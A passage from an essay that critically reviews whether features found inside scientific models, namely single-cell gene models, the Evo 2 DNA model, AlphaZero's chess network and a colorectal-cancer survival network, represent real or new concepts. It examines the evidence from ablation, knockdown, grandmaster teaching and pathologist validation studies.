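If two features are each active 1% of the time and are unrelated, they will coincide 0.01% of the time. If they coincide 0.08% of the time, eight times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 3. An algorithm then sorted the features into modules whose members had many strong links.

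| Layer | Unannotated features | In clusters of their own | In a module with annotated features | All features that belong to a module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,906 | 2.5% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 2,193 | 3.1% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| 11 | 2,015 | 2.3% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| 17 | 2,426 | 2.4% | 96.2% | 97.7% |

Kendiukhov acknowledges that the figures of 95–98.5% may have been nearly unavoidable. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together cover 96–99.5% of its features, so almost any feature will share a module with an annotated one. He also notes that features may be active together because they share statistical properties, such as being common, rather than biology.

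The last column weakens the evidence further, because unannotated features were slightly less likely than average to belong to a module. Across the four layers, 274 features belonged to no module, and 236 of them (86%) were unannotated, although unannotated features made up only 47% of all features. These 236 may be noise, or the features least like anything in the databases. Researchers could study so few individually.

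Another odd group is about 80 features in the first layer whose directions recur in four to ten layers. Only 3.7% of them are annotated, compared with 59.6% of the other features in that layer. They may track a general property of a gene, such as its overall activity, rather than a particular process.

*Causal Circuit Tracing* relies on a similarly weak comparison. When Kendiukhov ablated features in one layer, 91–95% of the features that changed in later layers also had strong PMI links to the earlier layer. About 90–95% of all features in those later layers had such links, so the agreement, which Kendiukhov presents as validation of both methods, was no better than chance.

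### Ablating features in the models

Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer uses its features. He chose 50 well-annotated features from layer 11, set each to zero in 200 cells, and compared the effect on genes that fit the feature's annotation with the effect on other genes:

specificity = |average change in output for matching genes| / |average change for other genes|

The median specificity was 2.36, and six features scored above 10. The highest score, 114.5, came from a feature that changed the output by −0.208 for matching genes and by only 0.002 for other genes. A feature with a specificity of 7.6 had a much larger effect, −2.799 for matching genes, so high specificity does not mean a feature is important.

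Some of the specificity also comes from the test's design, because a feature gets its annotation from the genes on which it is strongest, and removing it changes those same genes' activations the most. The result therefore shows that the model uses these features, but it is weaker evidence that their annotations are right.

In scGPT, the median was 0.98, and none of the 50 features tested exceeded 2. Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' expression values, so he gave every gene a value of 1, and scGPT received cells unlike any it had been trained on. This probably explains the result, which is therefore weak evidence about whether scGPT's features are specific.

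Results for well-annotated features may not apply to other features. In the journal version of the circuit-tracing paper, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), about 52% of links between annotated Geneformer features connected features that shared a database term. When Kendiukhov picked the starting features at random from those with annotations, rather than the best annotated, the share fell to 21.5–26.3%. That was still 2.5 to 3.1 times the rate expected by chance.

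The specificity score can't be calculated for an unannotated feature, because there is no list of matching genes. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) instead ablated 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5, using 20 cells for each, and counted the features in three later layers that changed consistently. All but eight of the ablations consistently changed at least one later feature.

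Of the 20 features with the most effects, eight were unannotated. We would expect about nine by chance, because 46% of all the features tested were unannotated. This better supports the conclusion that Geneformer uses unannotated features about as much as annotated ones than the paper's conclusion that unannotated features dominate the network's connections. It also rules out the idea that unmatched features are generally artifacts that the model ignores.

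In the same paper, Kendiukhov steered 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. Half of them had no annotation. The experiment raised each feature to five times its strength in immature cells and measured whether the model's output moved towards the pattern typical of mature cells. All three features from the last layer moved the output that way in every cell, and two of them were unannotated. But the four features from layer 11 moved it the other way in most cells. The shifts were tiny, at most about 0.003 in cosine similarity, but the experiment still gives some idea of what a feature does in the model without anyone having to name it.

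### Turning down genes in real cells

Ablation changes only the model, so for evidence from real cells, Kendiukhov used a published experiment in which Replogle and colleagues turned down one chosen gene in each cell with CRISPR interference. He ran 20 cells from each of 100 of these *knockdowns* through Geneformer and looked for features in layer 11 whose strength differed from that in untreated cells. Of the 100 knockdowns, 48 targeted transcription factors listed in TRRUST.

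At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 knockdowns, so the features do respond to knockdowns. But the features that changed matched the factor's known target genes for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. When Kendiukhov added immune, kidney and lung cells to the training data and retrained the autoencoder, the number rose to 5. None of the original three was among those five, which suggests that at least some of the matches were due to chance.

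He concludes that Geneformer represents which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. I think this is probably right, though the test was not very sensitive. A knockdown changed only about 2.5 features on average, which gives at most about 50 genes to compare with the factor's known targets. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of the true targets. Retraining on more kinds of cell makes the choice of cells a less likely explanation, but a larger or less sparse dictionary might still do better.

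A test on pairs of genes gave an even weaker result. The circuit-tracing preprint used links between features to predict whether turning down one gene would raise or lower another, and got the direction right 56.4% of the time. However, about 85% of the predictions were decreases, and so were 53–59% of the observed changes. With 59%, predictions that had nothing to do with the observations would still agree with them

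0.85 × 0.59 + 0.15 × 0.41 = 0.56

or 56% of the time. After correcting for this, the journal version found an advantage of only 0.03 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that the models contain a little information about gene control. The journal version also compared its predictions with records of where transcription factors bind to DNA, and the predicted pairs appeared there about twice as often as expected by chance. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* reports some further signal in the models' activations. It studies each gene's activations averaged over many cells, not individual features, so some of the information may be spread over many features.

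Attention, the mechanism that moves information between genes in these models, has been less promising. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) used attention to predict the effects of perturbing genes and got an AUC of 0.70, while simple predictors that used only properties of individual genes scored 0.81–0.88.

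### Patterns without causes

A feature can pass every test of stability and use and still not describe a cause. Suppose gene C turns on genes A and B whenever a cell prepares to divide. The activity of A and B will rise and fall together across millions of cells, a pattern biologists call *co-expression*. A feature for the pair will help a model predict B's activity from A's.

That feature might well reappear in every training run, and ablating it would make the model's predictions worse. But turning down A in a real cell would leave B unchanged, because only C controls B. The feature would affect the model's output without representing a causal link between A and B. Spearman's critics had the same worry about *g*, and in this case biologists can test it by turning down A and measuring B.

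A co-expression pattern could still be a new concept. If a feature picked out a group of genes that nobody had noticed were active together, it might identify an unfamiliar cell state, and biologists could look for that state in new samples. They would need knockdowns only to claim that one of the genes controls the others.

Researchers could also use the existing knockdown data in the opposite direction, starting with an unannotated feature and looking for genes that affect it. The full experiment covers about 2,000 genes, with roughly 300 cells for each. Researchers could search half of the cells for knockdowns that change the feature, then check the result in the other half. If knocking down one gene reliably changed the feature and knocking down most others did not, biologists would know a gene that affects the pattern before they had a name for it.

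### A feature for viral DNA in Evo 2

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, led the development of Evo 2, a model of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. The training data had no biological labels. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains how the two organisations decomposed layer 26 of the model's 32 layers, using equal amounts of DNA from organisms with complex cells and from bacteria and similar microbes. They used a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs, so complicated stretches of DNA can use more features than simple ones.

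The best-known result is a feature for *prophages*, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. The Evo 2 team found it by looking for features that were more active in stretches of DNA with prophages than in stretches without them. This search could find only features for concepts that people had already named.

The feature, f/19746, was active on known prophages in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It was also active in two kinds of places that were not labelled as prophages:

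- **CRISPR spacers.** Bacteria store short pieces of DNA from past invaders, including phages, between repeated sequences. The feature responded to these pieces, and also to artificial ones whose letters the researchers had scrambled. The team took this to mean that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages instead of memorising phage sequences. The feature must at least be using the surrounding arrangement, since scrambling destroys the phage sequence.
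- **Unlabelled regions.** The feature was active in some regions that geNomad, a standard program for finding viruses, had not marked. These regions contained genes often found in prophages, such as those for enzymes that insert DNA into a genome.

The unlabelled regions could be prophages that geNomad missed. But other mobile DNA carries similar genes, so the feature may respond to something broader than prophages, such as DNA that came from elsewhere. In that case, "prophage" would be the nearest familiar word for it.

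*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the feature works as a detector. The benchmark includes 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual prophage locations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

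This is a good result for a single feature, since the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples. The feature also scored higher than trained classifiers based on three of the six other DNA models in the benchmark. In some genomes, it was active almost only in prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA.

The LAMBDA paper offers two explanations. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or information about prophages may be spread across several features. A third possible explanation is that the feature represents a broader category of mobile DNA, which would also produce false alarms. Researchers could test this by checking whether the false alarms occur mostly in other kinds of mobile DNA.

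In the benchmark, the DNA models also flagged 305 regions that were not on the list of known prophages. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 possible ones. Most of the remaining 191 had only weak signs of phage DNA or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. One of the likely phages, in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, had genes for a phage's head and tail and for breaking open the host cell. The list was therefore incomplete, but fewer than one in ten of the unmatched regions were convincing additions.

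### Later work on Evo 2's features

*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) trained a new autoencoder on Evo 2 to help distinguish real insertions and deletions in human DNA from sequencing errors. One feature responded to deletions of *Alu* elements, sequences of about 300 letters that occur throughout the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped a known *Alu* element. The autoencoder was given no labels for these elements, but biologists had already named them.

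The features were less useful for filtering variants. Discarding the variants that activated error-related features gave an F1 score of 91.1%, lower than the 93.8% that accepting every variant would have given. A simple classifier that used 15 ordinary measurements scored 95.7%.

In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Evo 2's activations to find out how much information relevant to biosecurity the activations contain. They too were looking for something people had already defined.

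As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory test of an individual Evo 2 feature. Goodfire reported early signs that steering features could guide the DNA that Evo 2 writes, but called this considerably more complex than steering a language model. The existing laboratory results concern the model's designs. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, 16 of 285 phages designed with a version of the model trained further on similar phages could reproduce and inhibit their target bacteria. Those experiments did not test what any feature represents.

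## Teaching a machine's chess concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can test an unfamiliar chess concept by teaching it to players and giving them new positions to solve, whereas biologists need a laboratory to find out whether a feature in a cell model describes anything in a cell. Centuries of recorded games also give researchers a rough picture of what people already know about chess.

Much of this research concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human player without seeing a human game. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search algorithm. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to judge the positions they lead to. The network started with random weights and improved as AlphaZero played against itself.

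### Looking for human concepts first

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether AlphaZero's network had learned concepts that players already use. They took some of these concepts from Stockfish, a chess program whose rules for judging a position came from human experts. They also programmed 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained probes on every layer at many stages of the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games for each probe.

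Many of the probes did badly for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, the probes could predict many human concepts from the network's activations, although nobody had built those concepts in. Accuracy usually rose with depth until about the tenth of 20 layers, then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select the move or compute something that was not on their list of concepts.

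They decomposed the activations with non-negative matrix factorisation to look for concepts beyond the list. They could interpret some of the resulting features, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

The researchers also learned about AlphaZero's network from the probes' mistakes. One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, and in 12 positions its prediction favoured White far more than the real score did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. The score does not need to account for such captures because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during exchanges. McGrath and colleagues think AlphaZero's network does need to account for them, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange.

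### Do deeper layers leave human concepts behind?

In a different chess network, human concepts became much harder to detect in the deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% (guessing would give 50%).

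The results show only that those six concepts become harder to read from the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that these layers drift towards "alien representations", but the same results could occur without any unfamiliar concept replacing the six. The last layers have to produce a move, so they may not keep information about a knight outpost that the network has already taken into account. Similarly, the last layer of the supermarket's network might contain little except the number of days a banana will keep.

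The probes may also have had too few examples. The ordinary positions came from a collection of 1,500 that covers more than these six concepts. One type of probe received the activations for all 79 tokens, while the others received only one token's. It scored only 57–67% on ordinary chess, compared with 71–82% for logistic regression. Its input included the information the other probes used, so its low score must reflect how well it could learn from the data. Some of the decline in deeper layers could have the same cause.

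Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Probes that used their sparse-vector method lost 4 to 11 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the network memorised familiar patterns. However, the probes had also been trained only on ordinary chess positions, so they, rather than the network, may have failed to generalise.

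*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) measured how the moves favoured at each layer of a chess network would affect 93 Stockfish concepts. Most preferences were stable in the middle layers, then rose or fell smoothly towards the end. This looks more like the network changing how much weight it gives familiar concepts than abandoning them, though the study measured only familiar concepts and so cannot rule out others.

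### Extracting a concept from a plan

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted how many independent directions the activations occupied. AlphaZero's games occupied more directions than the grandmasters' games in two late layers, layer 19 (8,269 versus 7,857) and layer 23 (6,771 versus 6,544), so the researchers concentrated on those layers.

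Schut and colleagues treat this count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The differences are only about 5% and 3%, and the extra directions could reflect more unusual positions. They point out that the raw inputs from AlphaZero's games did not occupy more directions than those from human games. But the same pieces and squares can occur in many more combinations without adding a direction to the input, so this comparison only partly answers the objection.

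To find advanced concepts, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other. Elo is the standard chess rating, and a 75-point lead means an expected score of about 61%. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves.

For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Let *z<sub>t</sub>*⁺ be the network's activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z<sub>t</sub>*⁻ the activation after *t* moves of a worse line. The method looks for a list of numbers, *v*, that gives the preferred line a higher reading throughout:

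minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*⁻ for every *t*

Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the total size of the numbers in *v*, pushes most of them to zero. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality when the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also add worse lines that branch off after one or more moves of the preferred line, which gives *v* more conditions to satisfy.

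Suppose activations had only three numbers and each line lasted two moves. The conditions as written would allow *v* to be all zeros, so this example requires the preferred line's reading to be higher by at least 1.

| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0). Its readings are 1.5 and 2 for the preferred line, and 0.5 and 1 for the worse line. The second and third numbers get zero weight because each is higher in the preferred line after one move and lower after the other.

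This procedure resembles training a probe, except that the labels come from AlphaZero's search. Nobody has to name the concept, but the method can only find concepts that distinguish better plans from worse ones.

Finding a suitable *v* is also weak evidence by itself. An activation in layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, far more than the number of conditions set by a few lines of play, so some *v* will almost always fit. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply only to a single position, so they filtered the candidates twice.

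### Teaching another network

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each candidate, the researchers searched for other positions, which they call *prototypes*, in which *v* also gave the preferred line a higher reading. They then chose a "student", the latest saved version that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

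Student networks might improve from studying any of a stronger player's positions, so the researchers trained a comparison group on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that studied a concept's prototypes learned to solve new prototypes faster than this group. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students trained on prototypes reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This is good evidence that the prototypes share something a network can learn.

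However, the students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to have been better training material in general, and only part of the improvement was specific to the concept.

The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. If there had been 10,000 to begin with, 240 would have remained.

### Comparing concepts with human games

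The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in the activations from human games, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the main directions in those from AlphaZero's games, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on. They then measured how well the first *k* directions of each kind could rebuild *v*:

novelty = min<sub>β</sub> ‖*v* − Σ<sub>i</sub> *β<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>*‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖*v* − Σ<sub>i</sub> *γ<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>*‖²

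The first term is the error using the directions from human games, and the second is the error using the directions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if its score was positive for every *k* tested. This filter removed a further 27.1%, which would leave about 175 of the original 10,000.

The filter is easy to pass. A concept qualifies even if the difference between the errors is tiny, and each *v* has an advantage because it comes from AlphaZero's own games. The filter would be more convincing if familiar concepts extracted from the same games usually failed it.

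The score also measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. Players long thought the Berlin Defence, a reply to a common opening, was slightly worse than the main alternative. According to McGrath and colleagues, it became fashionable after the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik adopted it at the highest level. A sample of earlier top-level games might have contained little of it, even though players knew the move. Players may also understand a plan that rarely appears in games because opponents prevent it.

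The grandmasters' own reactions are better evidence of novelty. They described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new" and "not natural".

### The grandmasters' scores

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. A chess player's Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the 2022 study, so at least one of them already knew AlphaZero's play well.

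Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first chose a move in every puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle represented. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice.

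| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, or 44%, instead of 7 of 15.)

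All four grandmasters improved, but their combined net gain was only 11 puzzles, and nearly half of that came from one player. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32 across the 13 concepts. At 0.32, the average gain would still be 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it was probably not just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

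The five concepts without a gain are poor candidates for concepts that people cannot learn, because the experiment was too small to distinguish a failure to learn from bad luck. Each concept was tested with only four puzzles before the lesson and four after. Even if the lesson had raised the chance of solving every puzzle from 25% to 47%, whatever the concept, we would expect about three of the 13 concepts to show no change and two to show a fall, as happened here.

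### A bishop move with a hidden purpose

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3.

The detour weakens the protection around Black's king by leaving the pawn on h6 instead of h7, so the move that seems wasted is useful. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at six together. White comes out ahead despite the lost points because the pawn is on h6, and would be losing if it were on h7.

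In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice several moves later. The sacrifice opens lines near White's own king, something players normally avoid.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. They admit it is not immediately clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Players know each element, but AlphaZero combines them in a new way.

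The researchers built a graph linking the concept's vector to vectors for human concepts. The weight of each link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The AlphaZero concept had positive links in both directions with recapturing pieces. It also had a positive link to White's space and a negative link from it. The researchers interpret the links with space to mean that the plan gains space and is more likely when White has little.

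The graph links the concept to familiar ones but does not define it. Many plans gain space or recapture a piece, so a player who knew only these links could not find the bishop move.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Unlike the students in the teachability test, the grandmasters had no comparison group, such as other grandmasters taught with unrelated puzzles from AlphaZero's games. The players might therefore have learned something general, such as to distrust the obvious move. That would have helped, because the researchers had picked positions that a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong.

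Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that such experienced players already look for surprising moves and should be less open to this influence. That is plausible, but players used to surprising moves may still need a few examples to recognise which kind AlphaZero prefers.

The puzzles after the lesson were also different from those before it. The researchers divided them at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but each set had only four puzzles, so one easy puzzle can change a score by 25 percentage points. They gave each grandmaster different concepts to test more concepts overall, so nobody can compare players who had a particular lesson with players who didn't on the same puzzles.

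A crossover experiment would address both problems. Researchers could teach concept A to half of the players and concept B to the other half, then test everyone on both. If players learned the concepts, each group should do better on the one it had studied. A general taste for surprising moves would help both groups equally on both concepts.

The researchers marked an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. This is reasonable in positions where only one plan keeps the advantage, but elsewhere AlphaZero's preference may be partly arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained the network four times and looked at its replies to a standard opening. Two runs gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to the main alternative. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. A player can therefore learn to agree with one network without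 learning anything about chess.

Lichess published a different objection, that grandmasters may know a concept and see that it applies but miss a critical move later on. In the bishop puzzle, the right choice depends on a long sequence in which a single pawn decides whether the player wins or loses. AlphaZero calculates such sequences much better than people do. On this view, results on the first set of puzzles mostly reflected the players' weaker calculation, and it is unclear how much they learned about concepts.

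This explains the initial mistakes better than the improvement, since a short lesson is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate much better. But the players could have learned from AlphaZero's lines which unusual continuations were worth calculating. That counts as learning a concept only if the same kind of continuation works in new positions for the same reason.

It is also uncertain how much the concept vectors helped, because people can learn from a machine's moves alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human Go players improved after AlphaGo's unconventional play, in part by breaking away from traditional strategies. Those players studied games that were not organised by concept vectors. Researchers could measure the benefit of the vectors by giving one group puzzles sorted by concept and another group an equally difficult mixture of puzzles.

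Schut and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They add that puzzles varied in difficulty, that players may have overthought their answers, and that the lessons had a fixed time limit. Players could not try a move and see how AlphaZero would respond. The search for concepts was also limited to sparse vectors and assumed one concept per plan. Later papers can make the result sound firmer. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) refers to it as a discovery of "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans".

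AlphaZero's code and games are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the search for concepts in it. They can instead study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to extend the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela's network.

### Testing an idea on nearly identical positions

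A stricter test would check whether someone can tell when an idea applies and when it does not. Press and Golubev (2026) developed such a test for language models in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They asked models to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another by writing a short program that returns "true" for positions after the better move and "false" for positions after the weaker one.

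A model received four positions of each kind and wrote a program to separate them. Press and Golubev tested the program on 24 new positions: eight that followed the good move, eight that followed the weaker move, and eight "nearby negatives". In the nearby negatives, the player started with the good move but later squandered the advantage, so the board still looked much like the positive examples. The program's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. One program checked whether Black had a pawn on d6. It separated the original examples perfectly, but it also returned "true" for a nearby negative, because the pawn had nothing to do with the advantage.

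Across eight language models, the average score was 0.08 when the researchers simply asked for explanations. It rose to 0.24 when the models first built a collection of ideas more common in winning positions than in losing ones, then chose from that collection. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the second in 60% of 232 choices. The margin of error, from 49% to 71%, includes an even split.

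Most of the ideas were familiar, such as having more pieces or a dangerous pawn, but a few had no name. One required a two-point lead in pieces, counting only those within a block of central squares. Another compared the share of each player's legal moves that would risk losing the moved piece. Anybody can understand these ideas from a short description, but they may not be very useful, since an idea needed to be only one percentage point more common in winning positions to be included.

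The method requires every idea to be written as a program, so it would miss a concept that people can learn only from examples. Nearby negatives do not require a description, however, so researchers could use them to test grandmasters. After a lesson on the bishop manoeuvre, players could see pairs of positions where the queen sacrifice works in only one of the two. For example, it works when Black's pawn is on h6 but not when it is on h7. Press and Golubev showed the language models how play would continue, so that the models did not have to calculate. If researchers did the same for the players, a good score would be hard to attribute to better calculation.

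## Clinical follow-up of features found by machine

In the chess study, a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Medical researchers can use a better standard, patient survival, which is measured independently of the network.

The best-documented case concerns colorectal cancer. After a surgeon removes the tumour, a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. At stage II, the cancer has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall but has not reached the lymph nodes, which would make it stage III. Chemotherapy after surgery is standard at stage III but helps only a few patients at stage II, so doctors want better ways to tell who is at high risk.

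### From 200 clusters to one name

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts survival from images of colorectal tissue, developed with 3,652 cases from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. The network learned from the images and from when patients died of the cancer, without labels showing which parts of the tissue mattered. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 on two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients.

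Nine standard measures, such as the patient's age and the depth of the tumour, explained only 18% of the variance in the network's risk scores. To find out what explained the rest, the researchers cut the images into small square patches. They used a second network, trained to measure similarity between everyday photographs, to turn 100,000 of the patches into embeddings, which they grouped into 200 clusters with k-means. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of tumour patches in each cluster.

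Together, the 200 percentages explained 73% of the variance in risk scores in the first group of patients and 80% in the second. The researchers had adjusted these figures for the number of clusters. Without that adjustment, 200 random numbers would explain about 27% of the variance among 738 patients by chance. Ten of the clusters alone explained about 60%.

Pathologists described each of these ten clusters from 15 typical patches, without knowing how the network had scored them. Most of the descriptions used ordinary terms, such as low-grade tumour that forms tubules. One cluster consisted of out-of-focus regions. It was significantly associated with low risk in the first group of patients but not in the second, so it was probably a nuisance feature.

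Wulczyn and Liu (2023) recall in *Learning from deep learning* that cluster 72 stood out because it combined a high average risk with a distinctive appearance. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, while no other cluster averaged more than 0.97. Even patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading small vessels, a well-known sign of a poor outlook, averaged 1.03. The pathologists saw small groups of moderately to highly abnormal tumour cells among fat cells, and the researchers named the cluster the "tumor adipose (fatty) feature", or TAF. The amount of TAF in a tumour predicted survival almost as well as the whole network did, with an AUC of 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second.

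TAF predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category. This comparison was needed because much of the fat around the bowel lies outside its muscle, so TAF might only have shown that a tumour had grown deep, which pathologists already record.

The clusters came from the image-similarity network, not the one that predicted survival. Wulczyn and colleagues showed that the survival network gives these patches high scores, but they did not ablate anything inside it. TAF therefore describes what the survival network responds to, and that network may not have a single component for it.

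### Teaching pathologists to recognise it

Wulczyn and colleagues first tested whether people could learn the feature from examples. Five people studied 50 patches from the cluster, practised on another 50 with feedback, and then sorted 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster. The two pathologists got 87% and 90.5% right, and the three participants from other fields got between 90% and 95.5%. Recognising TAF may therefore take little training in pathology, although all five were co-authors of the paper and may have known the feature well.

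The patches from outside the cluster were chosen at random from tumour regions, and probably few contained much fat. Someone who looked only for fat might have scored almost as well. A harder test would use patches from other clusters that contain both tumour and fat.

Sorting patches is also easier than assessing a whole tumour, which may fill many slides. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whole-tumour assessment in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), using cases from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gut diseases, studied and discussed the example patches, looked at TAF at several magnifications, and practised on older cases until they agreed on how to classify it. They then examined the glass slides through an ordinary microscope, without knowing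 the patients' outcomes, and scored TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several) or widespread.

Working separately, the pathologists gave the same score in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance because most tumours don't have widespread TAF. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

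With observed agreement of 90%, the published kappa of 0.69 implies a chance agreement of about 68%, since (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) is about 0.69. For comparison, L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for invasion of small vessels, which pathologists have assessed for decades.

The pathologists settled their disagreements together and found TAF in 120 of the 258 tumours. The table shows how TAF was related to survival, after adjusting for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means patients died at twice the rate of the comparison group. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

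| Amount of TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unifocal, compared with absent | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal, compared with absent | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, compared with absent | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Multifocal or widespread, compared with the rest | 94 | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |

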